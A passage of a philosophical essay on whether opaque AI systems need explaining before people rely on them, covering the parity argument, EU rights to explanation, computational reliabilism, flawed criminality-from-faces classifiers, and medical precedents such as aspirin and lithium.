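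Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think it should be the kind that people give each other. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can explain the same behaviour at different levels. A physicist could explain a chess computer's move by its voltages, a programmer by its code, and an opponent by its aim of protecting the queen. Dennett calls the opponent's approach, which treats the computer as an agent with beliefs and goals, the intentional stance. We explain people in this way too, as when we say that Mary stayed in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons.

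An algorithm's owner can offer something similar without explaining the algorithm's internals. A car insurer might list how much each factor counted towards a customer's premium, or tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think this should generally be enough. They would apply stricter standards to decisions with higher stakes, so parole decisions would need regular independent reviews whether a board or a program makes them, and music recommendations would need much less scrutiny. They also allow that regulators might reasonably demand more of machines than of people if machines could become far more accurate and less discriminatory.

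In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparent AI. Hill rejects the second. He seems right to question that premise, because even if two decision makers are equally hard to explain, we may know far more about one of them in other ways.

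### What behaviour reveals about the inside

We know a great deal about other people because they are built as we are. Two thought experiments from the philosophy of mind help to show how much we rely on this knowledge when we infer what is going on inside someone from their behaviour.

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation with no intelligence at all. The number of conversations two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block supposed that programmers had written out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, and had stored the list in the machine. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It continues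 this way for the hour and does nothing else. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity for an hour and isn't intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on how it comes about. Nobody could build the machine, but the argument requires only that it be possible in principle. Even if a conversation offered only two sensible choices at each of 300 points, the list would need 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A long and sensible conversation with a real system is therefore good evidence that the system is not looking up whole conversations in a list, although it doesn't show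 what the system is doing instead.

Small lookup tables do exist, such as the one the modular-addition network in effect stored early in its training. The stored answers were right, so for those sums it did not matter how the network produced them. Likewise, someone who wanted an hour of sensible conversation would lose nothing by talking to Block's machine. But after the hour the machine has no stored replies left, while a person who has talked sensibly for that long can usually go on.

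Hilary Putnam's 1963 example is the reverse of Block's. His super-Spartans feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or flinch, though they may mention the pain in a calm and pleasant voice. In a more extreme version, they don't even talk about pain and pretend not to know what the word means. Putnam was arguing against logical behaviourists, who held that statements about pain are really statements about what people do or would do. This view is false if super-Spartans are possible. Putnam compared pain to a disease such as polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but the disease is really the virus that causes them, so someone can have it without symptoms. To find out whether the silent super-Spartans were in pain, an investigator would need evidence other than their behaviour, and Putnam imagined an instrument that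 could decode waves from their brains.

So something can behave intelligently without being intelligent, or be in pain without showing it, but behaviour is still useful evidence. A wince is excellent evidence that a person is in pain because the person has a nervous system like ours and pain makes us wince too. Philosophers have long objected that this argument from analogy generalises from a single case, oneself. Anatomy and evolution strengthen the argument, since they give independent reasons to expect one human nervous system to work much like another.

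The same background knowledge helps us judge what people can do. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, on a few roads, and then lets her drive anywhere in the country. He doesn't need to check that she can recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, because almost everyone who can see well enough to drive can do that. He knows which human abilities go together. He would learn much less from giving a driving network the same test, because the network might handle every roundabout correctly and still fail to detect the pedestrian in costume.

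This difference between people and machines is real, and it counts against the parity argument's second premise, that observed regularity is all that makes reliance right, because the examiner also relies on what he knows about human beings. But it doesn't show that we need to explain how a machine works before we rely on it. Police forces rely on sniffer dogs, whose sense of smell is very unlike ours, after training and testing them for the job. If we know less about how a system's abilities fit together, we could make up for it with more tests and more varied ones.

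Similarity can also make us overconfident. Across three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. The researchers think this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide, according to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society. For example, we know roughly how we would judge a job applicant, and assume that a recruiter does the same. We may well be wrong about the recruiter's reasoning, even if we are right to assume basic abilities such as reading.

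### What designers can be expected to explain

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022. Their leading example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed 189 people in October 2018. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor. The sensor failed and sent a false reading, and the system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is fair but would be of little use to anyone trying to prevent the next crash, who would need to know that the design depended on one sensor.

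People sometimes need this kind of explanation for human behaviour as well. If a neurological disorder makes a man shout obscenities, the disorder explains his behaviour better than any belief or desire does. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that such explanations are more feasible for algorithms. Investigators can often find out how an algorithm's design produced a decision, whereas neuroscientists can't usually do the same for a brain. Designers can also change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain, which makes them more responsible for what it does than for what another person does. Since both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be, Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should by default expect more from algorithms. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for instance when a stricter standard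 would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

Their other argument is about networks to which the intentional stance does not apply. Suppose that a network detects dogs in photographs by combining the values of certain pixels into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Even if the network would have given a different answer had the second pixel been blue, nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, and it is a poor guide to how the network will respond to the next photograph. A simpler model can approximate the network in terms people understand, but they cannot tell whether the approximation is faithful without independent access to what the network computes. If so, the insurer's style of explanation will not always be available. When it isn't, Günther and Kasirzadeh think we have to explain the decision by the network's design.

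A trained network's design may not explain its behaviour either. An investigator could find the fault in the aircraft system by reading the rules its engineers had written, but nobody wrote the dog detector's rules. The crash is therefore a good reason to disclose and investigate designs, but it does little to justify expecting an explanation that no one can give.

The point about responsibility is stronger, because it applies even where no explanation exists. A hospital can choose what kind of software to buy, whereas it cannot choose how its surgeons' brains are wired. If it chooses an opaque model when a readable one would do nearly as well, it ought to be able to explain why. Sometimes it will have a good reason. Babic and Cohen (2023) favour models that are readable from the start where they are appropriate, but acknowledge that these can involve real trade-offs in performance.

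Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that one algorithm can decide the cases of millions of people, while a single official reaches far fewer. They replied that some officials also have enormous reach, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that wide reach only makes the decisions more consequential. Their reply addresses the size of the effect but not how the errors are distributed. Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one misjudges may do better with another, whereas every copy of a model misjudges her in the same way. This is a good reason to examine widely used models more closely than individual officials, although the examination could consist of tests.

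### Being right and giving a reason

Unlike a network, a judge can also give reasons, answer questions about them and take responsibility for the result. Zerilli and colleagues discussed responsibility mainly as a matter of incentives. They argued that people need the threat of dismissal or prison because their motives can lead them astray, whereas a machine has no such motives to correct. But we also want a responsible official to listen to objections, recognise when she has made a mistake and put it right.

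Suppose a psychiatrist is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a prisoner will commit another crime, and she advises a parole board to keep a certain man in prison. Her record gives the board good reason to believe her, but the prisoner has a different concern. He may be one of the 5 per cent she gets wrong, and unless someone tells him what counted against him, he can't point out that the board has the wrong file or that he finished his treatment last year. Nobody has a similar complaint about a weather forecast, but it seems wrong to keep a man locked up and refuse to say why, even if the prediction about him is correct.

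People affected by a decision can therefore be owed a reason for it even when it is very likely to be correct. This limits the parity argument considerably. If its other premises hold, the argument shows that we may believe a well-tested network's outputs without an explanation, but not that an institution may use those outputs to exercise power over people without giving them a reason.

Reasons can also make decisions more accurate. Suppose one algorithm is right 99 per cent of the time, and another is right only 80 per cent of the time but gives an argument for each answer. If there are two possible answers and the algorithms' errors are independent, the first is right in about 96 per cent of the cases where they disagree, so without further information we should side with it. But if the second algorithm's argument points to a fact that settles the matter, such as an allergy in a patient's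 notes, a doctor who checks the notes can recognise that the first algorithm is wrong in this case.

### Which reasons a person needs

An explanation of a decision may refer to what caused it or to what makes it correct. In the stockings experiment, a pair's position was one cause of people's choices but no reason to think the pair was better made. Some philosophers argue that we should want justifiability from an algorithm, meaning that it helps people understand why its decisions are correct. They imagine an opaque network that recommends a decision and a second system that argues for the recommendation in terms people can check. The argument does not have to describe how the network reached its answer.

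In one of their examples, a man called Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy could give him a few more years, but it would also cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite, and he comes from a culture in which sharing food is central to life. An algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. If Dave and his doctor learn only that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation, they may reject it even though it is right for him. They would learn much more from an argument that the side effects would take away what he most values. Because algorithms generally rely on proxies like ethnicity, these philosophers conclude that information about how algorithms work has little value for the people affected.

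Their argument is convincing about Dave, whose doctor wants advice and is free to ignore it. It works less well when the person affected and the person deciding have different interests. Suppose a bank's network turns down an applicant because of her postcode, and a second system justifies the refusal on the basis of her modest income. Income may be a respectable reason for refusing, but if she finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address, the bank may turn her down again. Babic and Cohen make a related complaint about the algorithms that companies use to explain other algorithms after the fact. They describe these as "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to policymakers who want transparency.

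Defenders of justifiability reply that a human should make the final decision, and that she will base it on the argument in front of her, whatever caused the network's output. This is a good answer if she weighs the argument and is prepared to overrule the network. But she may not have time to weigh it in a bank that processes thousands of applications a day.

They also discuss a harder case, in which a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and explains that it requires 720, while it accepts white applicants in similar circumstances with any score above 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. An auditor who compared many decisions could discover the difference without looking inside the algorithm, and might learn more from this than from the formula. The applicant is in a much worse position, because he sees only his own refusal, and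 the reason the bank gave him is sensible.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish several purposes an explanation can serve. It can help justify using a model at all, which they consider mainly a matter for experts, who can test the model and publish the results. It can offer recourse by telling a rejected applicant what to change before she applies again. Or it can make a decision contestable, which they define as giving the person enough information to support a demand that the decision be revoked.

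Counterfactual explanations describe how the output would change if certain inputs were different, as in "your loan would have been approved if your income had been $5,000 higher". They are easy to produce and understand, and they don't require examining the model's internals. They suit recourse well, but Huang and Grote find them an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation, which are often what a person would need to contest.

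A hypothetical lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of dollars and subtracting 10 for every missed payment, and it approves anyone who scores at least 30. One applicant earns $35,000, and her file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. Her score is 35 − 10 = 25, so the lender refuses her. If the lender tells her, correctly, that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough, she might spend a year trying to earn it and never discover the mistake, without which she would have scored 35. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. If this applicant asked what would have happened with no missed payments, she would learn that the lender would have approved her, and she would know which line of her file to check.

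In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg doubt that any of this supports a general right. They argue that such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than others to get what its defenders want. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Audits would have done more than individual explanations to expose the bank with two thresholds. But because audits find patterns, they are unlikely to catch a single error, such as a stranger's missed payment in one applicant's file. The applicant is the person most likely to notice that error, if someone gives her the information she needs.

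### What European law requires

European courts have had to decide what information people can demand about automated decisions that affect them. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this fell short of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had already told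 her enough. She went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

The court ruled in February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of her data the company used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which will decide how much she may see.

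The ruling takes a middle position in the philosophical debate. A company does not have to account for every weight in a network, and handing over the weights would not satisfy the court. But the words "actually applied" seem to exclude an argument composed afterwards, however plausible. The right also doesn't depend on the error rate, so a lender that doesn't know how a customer's data affected her score can't meet its duty by proving that its scores are usually accurate.

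This right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The court has interpreted this broadly. In 2023, it held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

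Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

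Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but has no effect yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments when the amendments were still a proposal, explained that Article 86 might already apply, but that nobody would be subject to it until the classification rules applied too. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after glancing at an AI system's ranking may therefore have to wait until December 2027 for this right to an explanation, whereas a customer whom a lender refuses because of a credit score can already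 demand one.

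## Whether a reliable record can justify trust without an explanation

A lender may owe a customer an explanation even if its credit scores are accurate. A doctor reading a network's diagnosis, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe it. The second premise of the parity argument is that a record of regular behaviour is all she needs to do so. Philosophers have debated similar claims about knowledge for decades.

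### Access to the workings or a reliable process

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) compares two accounts of when someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output. The transparency account requires that somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and that the believer has reasons to think the algorithm really reached it that way. Today's large language models do not meet both conditions, however good their records are, but the modular-addition network does, because Nanda and colleagues found its method and confirmed it by removing parts of the computation.

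Durán defends computational reliabilism, which drops both conditions. It holds that someone is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time, and by "true" Durán means good enough for the purpose at hand. He adds that people must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", such as validation methods and expert knowledge.

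The view comes from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that it is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected with the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought the belief was irrational, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch.

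The parity argument avoids this objection because it concerns systems that people have checked. If a friend had written down Norman's last 500 hunches and found them all correct, she would have good reason to believe the next one. She could state and defend that reason, so even a philosopher who thinks justification requires such reasons could accept it. Someone can therefore reject the transparency account without becoming a reliabilist.

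### More than a count of correct answers

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A system can therefore have a record of correct outputs without being reliable. For example, a thermometer that sticks below freezing may have a perfect record at the end of the summer, but it should not be relied on in winter.

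Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for signs of it and sorts them into three types. The first, technical performance, includes error rates, validation against real data and the past success of the programming methods used. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether people with the right expertise chose the data and settings, and whether the algorithm's categories connect with established theory. The third, which he calls the social construction of reliability, covers the replication, testing and debate through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm and its results. He thinks good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with good scientific practice.

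His example of success is a system from the company BenevolentAI that searches a map of known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Although the system drew on a large body of medical knowledge, other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely agreed, and work on the drug continued.

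Many of these indicators seem better treated as evidence that an algorithm is reliable, though Durán writes as if they make it reliable. Careful coding does, but a debate among doctors does not change how often a program is right unless somebody alters the program afterwards. Either way, the theory closest to the parity argument's second premise does not support it as stated, because Durán thinks we can lack enough reason to believe the next output even when the record is good.

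### A network said to recognise criminals

Durán's main example of a good score that should not convince anyone is a network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the original study with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", 330 showed wanted suspects and had been published by the authorities, and a city police department supplied the rest. The 1,126 photographs of "non-criminals" came from the internet. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness.

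They trained four kinds of classifier and tested each on photographs held back from training. The best, a convolutional neural network (a type often used for images), classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for about 61 per cent.

The network also had an area under the curve of 0.9540. This means that if we pick one "criminal" and one "non-criminal" photograph at random, the network will give the "criminal" photograph the higher score about 95 per cent of the time. The network classified 89.51 per cent of the faces correctly, but Durán misreads the area under the curve as meaning that it classified about 95 per cent correctly.

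Wu and Zhang worried that the classifiers might have overfitted by learning accidental details of a small set of photographs. So they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the classifiers. Average accuracy fell to 48 per cent, with error rates of about 50 per cent for both labels. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two sets of photographs could explain the original result.

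The two sets of photographs probably did differ, but the test could not show how. Random labelling removes any connection between the labels and crime, but it also removes any connection with where the photograph came from, how the man was feeling or what he did for a living, so the classifiers would have failed on random labels whichever of these they had been using.

Wu and Zhang tried to rule out the possibility that the network was recognising traces left by particular cameras. They added enough visual noise to hide such traces, and the network still classified about 77 per cent of the photographs correctly. But the noise might not have hidden facial expressions. The criminals' photographs were government-issued portraits, whereas organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Critics suggested that the network was detecting smiles.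 Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. They also admitted that they could not control for the men's socioeconomic status, and guessed that doing so would reduce accuracy.

### What it takes to reject a good score

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily a classifier can achieve high accuracy without learning anything about crime. They took 1,721 police photographs from one collection and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another, and labelled the first set "criminal" and the second "non-criminal". They trained a fairly simple classifier on 60 per cent of the images, and it labelled 95.86 per cent of the remainder correctly. When they gave it 689 faces from a third collection, which they expected to contain almost no convicted criminals, it labelled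 63 per cent of them criminal.

This experiment partly supports the second premise. The researchers exposed the fault by observing more outputs, without examining the classifier's internals. But they tried a third collection because they knew that photographs from the same source tend to resemble one another in ways unrelated to the people in them. They recognised the result as absurd because they already knew roughly how many of those people were criminals. A classifier can always be tested further, and its past outputs don't show which tests are worth running.

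Background knowledge also gave them a reason to doubt the idea before any experiment. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Nobody can say which photographs should be labelled "criminal", because none of these events changes a face in a distinctive way. Laws also vary, so using marijuana may be a crime in one US state but not in the next.

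These arguments make it very implausible that faces carry a mark of criminality, but they do not rule out a weak statistical link. Poverty, for example, might affect both how people look in photographs and how likely they are to be convicted. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study that took all its photographs from the same source and asked people to judge who had been convicted. Their accuracy was low but above chance. The study's conclusion warned against using the results in criminal justice.

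Durán thinks an explanation of the network would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by citing the same functions that produced it. Bowyer and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a nonsensical explanation might lead a developer to notice the flaw. Wu and Zhang did look for the facial features that best separated the two groups, and found that the criminals had, on average, more curved upper lips, inner eye corners slightly closer together, and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. They took these to be features of criminals' faces, while critics attributed them to the absence of a smile. So explanations can expose a bad method, but only to someone with enough background knowledge to recognise that it is bad.

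The second premise is therefore too strong, as the driving examiner's case suggested and the face classifiers confirm. Observed regularity supports a prediction about new cases only when we have some reason to think that the new cases are like the old ones in the ways that matter. But critics discredited the face classifiers with knowledge of photography and crime, which didn't require reading a network's weights. A defender of the parity argument could revise the premise to say that we are right to rely on a system when people have found its behaviour regular and have good grounds for thinking that their checks covered the important differences between cases. This premise still doesn't require an explanation of the internals, though meeting it requires much more from whoever does the checking.

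### Which cases the record covers

A success rate is calculated over some class of cases, and any one case belongs to many classes. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way of choosing the right class. This is known as the generality problem.

Figures from Wu and Zhang's reply illustrate this. They wanted to calm journalists who had taken the 89 per cent figure to mean that a man the network labelled criminal almost certainly was one. They assumed that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and that 0.36 per cent of men are criminals. In a population of 100,000 men, the network would then be right far more often when it labelled a man non-criminal than when it labelled him criminal.

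| Class of cases | Number of men | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 100,000 | 93% |
| Men labelled "non-criminal" | about 92,700 | 99.96% |
| Men labelled "criminal" | about 7,300 | 4.4% |

Even if the original scores held for the general public, which is doubtful, the network would classify 93 per cent of all men correctly, but more than 95 per cent of the men it flagged would not be criminals. A police officer deciding whether to believe that a flagged man is a criminal should use the last row. Wu and Zhang strongly opposed any practical use of their method.

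It is often hard to choose which past cases to judge a new one by. Suppose a network reads 1,000 chest scans and gets 942 right. It is right about 882 of the 900 scans from fixed machines, or 98 per cent, but only 60 of the 100 from portable ones. A doctor with a portable scan should expect an accuracy of 60 per cent rather than 94. But her patient is also under 30, and only four of the portable scans came from people that young. The network got all four right, but four scans are too few for a reliable estimate. As she narrows the class, it fits her patient better but contains fewer tested cases. If she narrowed it to this one scan, she would not know whether the network's accuracy was 100 per cent or zero.

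There is no formula for picking the right class, so she has to know something about scanners and lungs to judge that the type of machine matters and the day of the week doesn't. A patient comparing surgeons' survival rates faces the same difficulty, so the generality problem is no special reason to distrust machines. But we usually have a better idea of which differences between cases affect a person's performance than a machine's.

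Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only "locally", citing Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. The system appeared to succeed in the United States, although Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its achievements. Hospitals in South Korea and Denmark then tried it, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The mismatch doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but results from American patients did not justify the same confidence elsewhere.

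A record can also stop applying because people start acting on it. Durán describes a system that accurately predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Doctors assumed that the patients being compared had received the same care, but the care had differed with the patient's background. If a hospital treated asthmatic patients as low-risk and gave them less care, it would create cases that the record didn't cover.

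### Whether doctors can trust an opaque diagnosis

In a 2021 exchange about computational reliabilism in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in believing a black-box algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable. As Ganapini (2021) summarises their case in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, tools for interpreting an algorithm can add to people's trust in it but do not by themselves give sufficient reason for that trust. Durán and Jongsma also argued that believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it, since a doctor still has to interpret the recommendation in light of the patient's situation. Ganapini agreed with much of this but found the proposed reliability indicators "still quite unclear".

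Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, supported their central claim. He endorsed their comparison with MRI scanners, which doctors use and take responsibility for without fully understanding, and added that doctors may not know how they arrive at their own opinions. The comparison shows that a user doesn't need to understand a device. But physicists and engineers do understand how an MRI scanner turns radio signals into a picture, and doctors can rely on their knowledge. There may be no such expert for a large neural network.

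Hospitals try to reduce errors by finding what contributed to each failure and changing the system so that it doesn't happen again. Lang objected that if nobody can find out why an algorithm failed, hospitals may have to accept that it is, say, 97 per cent accurate and that the other 3 per cent of patients will go on being harmed. He doubted that retraining would always fix the fault, or fix it quickly.

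This shows that two equally accurate systems may differ in value because engineers can repair one more easily than the other, though not that a doctor is wrong to believe a 97 per cent accurate algorithm. Testing can make up for part of this difference. If it shows that the errors mostly occur on portable scans, a hospital can stop using the network for those scans without knowing why it fails on them. If no one can detect a pattern in the errors from outside, Lang's worry remains.

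Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling. They granted that a doctor might be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, but thought that in medicine the line between epistemic considerations about belief and moral considerations about action was not always clear.

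Defining reliability as being right "most of the time" ignores which kinds of error a system makes. If one patient in 200 has a certain cancer, a network that never reports it will be right 99.5 per cent of the time and medically useless. A network that reports it too readily will find more tumours but lead to more biopsies on healthy people. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis. That decision is partly moral, and it is made before the doctor sees any output.

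Thomas J. Mitchell argues more modestly in *Philosophy & Technology* that opacity should not entirely prevent trust in AI systems, though he leaves open other reasons for distrust. He accepts that people can neither reliably predict what modern AI systems will do nor easily examine afterwards how they did it. Some people infer from this that nobody can trust such systems, which seems too quick, because we can often predict that an answer will be right without being able to predict the answer. Few people know what 4,871 × 6,392 is before they type it into a calculator, but they are right to expect a correct result. To trust a system, we need to be able to predict how well it will perform, which opacity makes harder but not impossible.

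### Support from outside the network

Trust in an opaque system is much better justified when another method can confirm some of its results. AlphaFold2 earned its reputation in a blind competition to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Laboratories can measure a structure by scattering X-rays from crystals of the protein. Errors in such a measurement have different causes from errors in a neural network, so if both methods produce the same intricate shape, the best explanation is that the protein has that shape. Chemistry provides a further check, because a predicted structure with two atoms in the same place must be wrong, whatever the network's record.

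In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask when astronomers can trust opaque methods to study objects that nobody can visit. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to image the surroundings of black holes. Its data have large gaps, so many images would fit them, and software has to fill in what is missing. The collaboration hasn't used machine learning for its official images, but it collects data faster than it can analyse them, and machine learning could speed up the analysis.

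Doboszewski and Elder propose that training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and that researchers should track any bias from their own design choices. Researchers should also test a method on objects they have already studied by other means. If they use it to explore something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Where such checks are available, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to insist on methods that people can explain.

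One example is a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. More than 11,000 volunteers marked asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a neural network to find others. The network found 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them. Astronomers have no reason to doubt the trails they verified just because nearly a third of the network's finds went unconfirmed.

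A network can be accurate for reasons that don't hold beyond its training data, and without an independent check this may go unnoticed. Using 2,000 simulated universes with about a million galaxies, researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter a universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent, but when it was trained on one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another. Because the network is opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which part of what it had learned did not carry over.

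A similar concern applies to PRIMO, a machine-learning method used to sharpen the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO does not use a deep neural network and is fairly easy to understand. However, it learned what black holes look like from 30,720 snapshots of computer simulations, and no simulation of this type fully matches observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To test whether PRIMO simply reproduced its training data, researchers trained it on random patterns instead. It could still reconstruct images of black holes, although less efficiently.

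Agreement between methods is convincing only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two networks trained on the same faulty simulations might agree perfectly and both be wrong. Doboszewski and Elder accept that several machine-learning methods could support one another if researchers can show that the methods are independent. To show this, researchers may not need to explain either network's internals, but they need to know what data and assumptions went into each.

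## How engineers and doctors use things they cannot explain

Doctors and engineers relied on things they could not explain long before neural networks existed. The second premise of the parity argument is that they were right to do so because they had observed that these things behaved regularly. The case of the face classifiers suggests that people also need reason to think their checks covered the differences that matter. Doctors and engineers have had several kinds of reason to think so, and two disasters show what can happen when one of them is missing.

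### Medicine with and without theories

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine rightly values demonstrated benefit above theories of how treatments work, and that medical AI should be judged the same way. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand by citing its loads and materials, and critics of opaque systems often expect similar explanations from medical experts. London replied that engineers can do this because they know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge, whereas knowledge of the causes of disease has many gaps. He compared many doctors to Aristotle's "empirics", who know from experience that chicken is good for people but don't know why. Aristotle thought such people often get better results than those who know only the theory.

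Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In the 1990s researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to smokers and others at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing 28 per cent more lung cancers than those taking a placebo. London also pointed out that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most have some theory behind them.

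London concluded that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths. He would limit each AI system to the tasks for which trials have shown it to be accurate, compare it with existing care, and keep auditing it in use. Some philosophers reply that a less accurate tool might save more lives if doctors understood it better and so used it better. Their argument is a good reason to measure what happens to patients as well as how often the tool is right, which London also recommended.

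### Aspirin, lithium and anaesthetics

Aspirin is one of London's examples. A chemist at Bayer made it in pure form in 1897, and the company began selling it in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of aspirin and similar painkillers. The explanation came in 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's use in pregnancy, describes later studies that found it also stops platelets from making a substance that helps blood clot.

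Eighty years of use had not revealed all of aspirin's dangers. In 1980 American researchers reported a link between the drug and Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Health authorities warned parents, and the number of reported US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Because cases were being collected, researchers could discover the link and authorities could act on it without knowing how aspirin contributed to the illness.

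Psychiatrists use lithium to treat bipolar disorder, though its mechanism is still unproven. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, describes its discovery as something of a "comedy of errors". The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients in the 1940s because of speculations about uric acid that proved completely false. Cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and lithium poisoning killed people around the world.

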